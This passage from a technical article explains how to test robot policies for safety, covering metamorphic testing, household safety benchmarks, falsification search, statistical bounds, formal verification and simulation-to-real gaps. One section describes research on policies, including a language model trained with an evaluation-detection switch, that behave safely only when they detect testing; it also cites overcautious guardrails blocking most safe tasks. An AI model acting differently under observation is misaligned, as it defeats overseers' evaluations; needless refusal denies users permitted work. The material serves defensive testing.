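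| The mug moves 20 cm | The path shifts by about 20 cm | The robot is repeating a memorised movement |
| "Don't fill the mug" replaces "fill the mug" | No pour | The robot ignores the instruction |
| A hand covers the mug | No pour | The robot misses or ignores the hazard |
| The hand moves away again | The robot pours | The robot was stuck or refuses too much |
| Someone says "stop" during the pour | The kettle is upright within half a second | The robot cannot be interrupted |

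A robot that always replays the same pour passes the first four tests. A robot that never moves also passes the tests with "don't" and the covered mug, but fails when the mug moves or the hand goes away. Testers need those rows to detect overcautious systems such as RoboSafe, which blocked about 90% of safe tasks in the guardrail benchmark.

A policy's choices can be partly random, so testers should also repeat the original run several times unchanged to see how much the movement varies on its own.

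### Fault counts from 9,320 pairs

In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five VLAs on two simulated robots. They made five changes to each of 1,864 runs in which the robot had completed its task. The robot's path should have stayed the same when they replaced a verb with a synonym, added an irrelevant object or altered the brightness. It should have changed when they negated the instruction or moved the target.

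The Fréchet distance was used to measure the difference between two paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both reach the end. A separate program checked whether the robot had completed the task.

| Threshold for a difference in path | Faults found only by comparing paths | Faults found only by the task check | Faults found by both |
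|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

Comparing paths flagged 77% of the 9,320 pairs at the strictest threshold, 48% at the middle one and 25% at the loosest. These totals are weak evidence of how reliable the robots were, because Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of similar pairs would exceed thresholds set this way, regardless of how reliable the robots were.

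Two experts described a sample of 192 failures from video. The task check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while comparing paths also exposed collisions, unsteady movement and needlessly long routes. However, a broken relation is only a potential fault. At the loosest threshold, adding an object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations. But the new object was only 10 cm from the target, so some of the robots may have been sensibly steering around it.

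Path distance is also a poor measure of whether a safety rule holds. Two paths 15 cm apart can both stay well away from people, and two identical paths can both cross somebody's hand. A better test of the knife rule would calculate the rule's margin in each run, require both margins to be positive, and compare them. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) lets experts in the application decide how large a difference counts as a fault and notes that safety-critical settings may need a stricter threshold.

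Some testers use a VLM to judge videos of the robot. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT and a Gemini model on over 1,000 videos of four tasks. Gemini had higher recall and GPT higher precision. Neither model's stated uncertainty reliably indicated whether its verdict was correct, so testers can't rely on it to choose which verdicts people should review.

### Whether the robot wiped the plate first

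A household robot can also do the right things in the wrong order. If it puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine, but the apple has touched the dirt. Lu, Chen and colleagues built the *IS-Bench* benchmark to catch such mistakes. It has 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks, some of which appear only after the robot acts. For example, the robot may not see stains on a plate until it takes the plate out of a cupboard.

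Each safety condition has a trigger. For about 24% of the risks, the program checks the condition just before a risky step, such as placing food on the plate. For the other 76%, the risky step requires a later action, such as turning off the stove after cooking. The robot completes a task safely only if it reaches the goal and meets every condition that it triggered.

An ordinary test of the final state would usually detect a stove left on, so the checks before a risky step add the most to it. The detailed record also helps explain failures. If a simulated kitchen catches fire, the final state may not show whether the robot left the burner on or put something flammable beside it.

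The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Gemini 2.5 series, which are now old. Every model tested completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. Telling them to identify risks before planning improved safety by 9.3% on average but reduced task success by 9.4%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was noticing the risks.

### Searching for a violation

Random testing may spend most of its time on easy scenes. Falsification searches for hard ones, often guided by the margin of a temporal-logic rule. Suppose the knife rule's smallest margin is 0.4 when a person approaches at 0.6 m/s and 0.15 at 0.8 m/s. The search would then try 1 m/s, the fastest approach in the covered range. If the margin becomes negative, the tester has a counterexample and can stop.

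A search guided only by the margin can keep finding the same fault. *FATE-VLA* (2026) describes a method that first runs varied scenes and trains a small model on the results to predict which new scenes will cause failures. The method then favours scenes that are likely to fail but differ from those already run, and retrains the small model as results come in.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) compares three ways of finding difficult but feasible scenes. Random scenes caused few failures in the two stronger VLAs. A search that only maximised failures found as many difficult scenes as one that also optimised for variety, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Further training on the varied scenes improved the VLAs' success on difficult scenes by up to 43.78%, but slightly reduced it on the standard tasks. Testers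 need to search again after such training, because the changed policy may have new weaknesses.

The search must also stay within the covered range. A survey of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), describes the main difficulty as finding scenarios that expose failures but could really happen. If a hand appeared from nowhere above a mug, any kitchen robot would fail, and the developer would learn nothing useful.

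A search that finds no violation does not guarantee that the invariant holds, as Manganaris and colleagues point out. Nor does a search measure the failure rate, because it tests deliberately chosen scenes. For example, ten violations in 1,000 searched scenes would not mean that the robot fails 1% of the time at home.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Random trials can give a rate. Suppose the robot breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each run, and testers see no violations in $n$ independent runs. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

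$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 runs and no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 1%. With 60 such runs it is about 5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Success rates are just as uncertain. NVIDIA calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one rate to within ten points takes about 100 real runs. It also calculates that testers can distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points by running both on 57 matched cases, which takes fewer runs than testing each policy on separate cases.

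All these figures assume independent runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots perform industrial tasks one after another without a reset, warns that each task depends on the state left by earlier ones. Counting each task as an independent run would therefore understate the uncertainty.

The same problem arises if testers record 300 clean pours in only ten kitchens. Suppose the lighting in each kitchen determines whether the robot always or never pours safely there. Thirty pours in one kitchen then provide no more evidence than one, and ten kitchens with only safe pours give an upper bound of about 26% on the share of kitchens where the robot pours unsafely. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning to unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters rather than the number of runs.

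A bound also applies only to the conditions that testers sampled. Three hundred clean runs with matt worktops provide little evidence about safety with glossy ones, where reflections might cause errors in the person detector. Testers could make the kitchen robot's task harder in stages, as Macaluso and colleagues did in their work, to find out where it begins to fail. For example, they could test it with one person at the counter, then two, then five. The results can show a decline before the robot meets a crowd, but they don't extend the bound to untested crowds.

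### Someone who keeps trying

Even a low rate per attempt can add up. If the robot gives way to manipulation in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

After 300 clean runs, the violation rate could still be 1%, and at that rate someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per attempt must be about 0.01% or less. Showing this by random trials would take about 30,000 clean runs.

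Real attempts are rarely independent, because people learn from earlier refusals. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Testers who draw 300 phrasings at random will miss it 74% of the time, and their bound of 1% will be correct, since the average rate is only 0.1%. Random testing measures only the average over phrasings,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate of phrasing $i$ and $K$ is the number of phrasings. A persistent person can reuse whatever works, so the largest $p_i$ matters more. To estimate that, testers need to search as this person would, and should report how many attempts they made and how many people or programs made them.

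Assuming that attempts are independent can also make the estimate too pessimistic. If 1% of robots always give in and the others never do, 100 attempts on one robot are no more likely to produce a success than a single attempt.

Testers can't run 30,000 trials of every rule, so they have to set priorities. Kolhar warns against a common engineering score that multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A catastrophic failure rated 10, 1 and 1 gets the same score as a trivial one rated 1, 1 and 10, so a tester who relied on this score might spend as many runs on one as on the other.

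### What formal verification can cover

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every case. For example, a tiny network might set the robot's approach speed to $v = \max(0,\, 2d - 1)$, where $d$ is the distance to a person in metres. A single calculation shows that the speed is between 0 and 0.2 m/s for every $d$ from 0.5 to 0.6.

Larger networks are harder to check because such intervals lose information. If two parts of the network both compute $v$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but a simple interval calculation treats the two values as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

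Manganaris and colleagues describe a trade-off between what a method can prove and the size of system it can handle:

| Approach | What it does | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Divides the world into discrete states and explores every possible run | Smallest |
| Reachability analysis | Calculates which states the robot could reach | Moderate |
| Certificate functions | Use a function, such as a barrier function, to prove that the robot stays in a set or settles down | Largest of the three |
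| Run-time monitoring | Watches for errors while the robot works | Already in use on real one-armed and two-armed robots, with weaker guarantees |

The number of states quickly becomes too large for model checking. Dividing each of a seven-joint arm's 14 state variables into only ten values gives $10^{14}$ states, before including people or other objects.

Certificate functions scale better but prove fewer kinds of property. If the certificate is learned, developers can use a solver to look for a state where it fails, add that state to the training data and repeat. If the solver proves that no such state remains, the certificate is valid for the model.

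Many current verification tools handle only networks of shallow or moderate depth with piecewise-linear functions. The most capable robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, whose verification is at an early stage. Even if a tool could handle a VLA's size, proving that the VLA never pours when a hand is over the mug would require a mathematical definition of which camera images show a hand. Proving a property of a safety filter that receives measured distances is much more realistic and doesn't require analysing the VLA.

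### A policy that behaves only during tests

Suppose the kitchen robot passes every test in the laboratory. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that such results cannot identify what a model will do elsewhere. The paper concerns language models, but the argument applies to any learned policy. It has three premises:

1. Testers observe the model in only a finite set of situations.
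2. The model can respond to cues that are correlated with being tested.
3. At least two possible policies behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

The two policies then give every possible set of test results the same probability, so no number of further tests of the same kind can tell them apart. This can happen without any intention to deceive on the model's part. A robot might pour carefully only when it sees the coloured tape on the laboratory floor, because the tape was always there when it learned to pour carefully.

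Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route during testing, but they are present only half the time in later use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In later use, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%.

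The third premise supplies most of the proof's conclusion, so a critic can accept the proof and still doubt that ordinary training produces such policies. Santos-Grueiro responded by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to give one label when a message said the model was under evaluation and another when it didn't. The model chose the correct label on every new prompt. This shows that a model can easily learn such a switch, but not how often one would arise by accident, because the training rewarded the switch directly.

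The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the messages, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. Testers who varied their cues would have noticed that something was wrong, though they might miss a more robust switch.

The best reply is that developers do not need to identify the policy. They need to know how it will behave in use, and they can make the tests resemble use. Let $I$ be the information, in natural units, that the robot's observations carry about whether it is in a test, assuming tests and use are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro proves that

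$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

where $V$ is the total variation between the robot's actions in tests and in use. If the robot's observations reveal nothing about which it is in, $I = 0$ and its actions have the same distribution in both. Unannounced checks during ordinary work therefore support a claim about that kind of work. However, the standard is strict. If $I$ is 0.005, less than 1% of the information needed to tell tests from use with certainty, the bound still allows a difference of ten percentage points. Limiting the difference to one point requires $I$ to be no more than 0.00005.

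Developers can also use protections that work whatever the policy does. If its sensors and its model of the robot are accurate, a verified distance filter constrains a policy that behaves safely only during tests as much as it constrains any other policy. For hazards that no filter can measure, Santos-Grueiro recommends examining the policy's internal activations, which may differ even when its behaviour doesn't, but does not claim that current tools for this give reliable guarantees.

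### From the simulator to the real kitchen

Simulated tests are easy to run. Valle and colleagues' experiments took about 61 hours of computing, and no one had to reset objects by hand. But a simulator is easy to tell apart from a real kitchen. According to NVIDIA, simulated images do not yet match the visual quality of real ones. If developers train a policy on images from the same simulator they use for testing, a high score may show only that the policy has memorised the setting.

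Small errors in the simulated physics also matter. If the simulated arm starts braking 0.1 seconds sooner than the real one, a blade moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm further in reality, so a robot that narrowly satisfies the knife rule in simulation could break it in a real kitchen. Engineers can find some timing errors by connecting the robot's real control hardware to a simulated kitchen, but this won't show how a wet mug slips in a real gripper.

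*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid interval for real performance. A simple version uses the real trials to correct the simulated failure rate. Suppose the robot fails 20% of 10,000 simulated tasks. Testers then recreate 100 of these tasks with a real robot, which fails 26 of them, while the simulated robot failed 20. Adding the six-point difference to the simulated rate gives an estimate of 26%. If the real and simulated results disagree in eight of the 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 8.6 from the real trials alone.

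This works less well for rare violations. Suppose testers see no violations in 10,000 simulated runs or in 100 real ones. Violations that the simulator misses could still occur in up to about 3% of real runs, and more simulation cannot reduce that figure. To lower it to 1%, testers need about 300 real runs without a violation, in kitchens like those where the robot will work.
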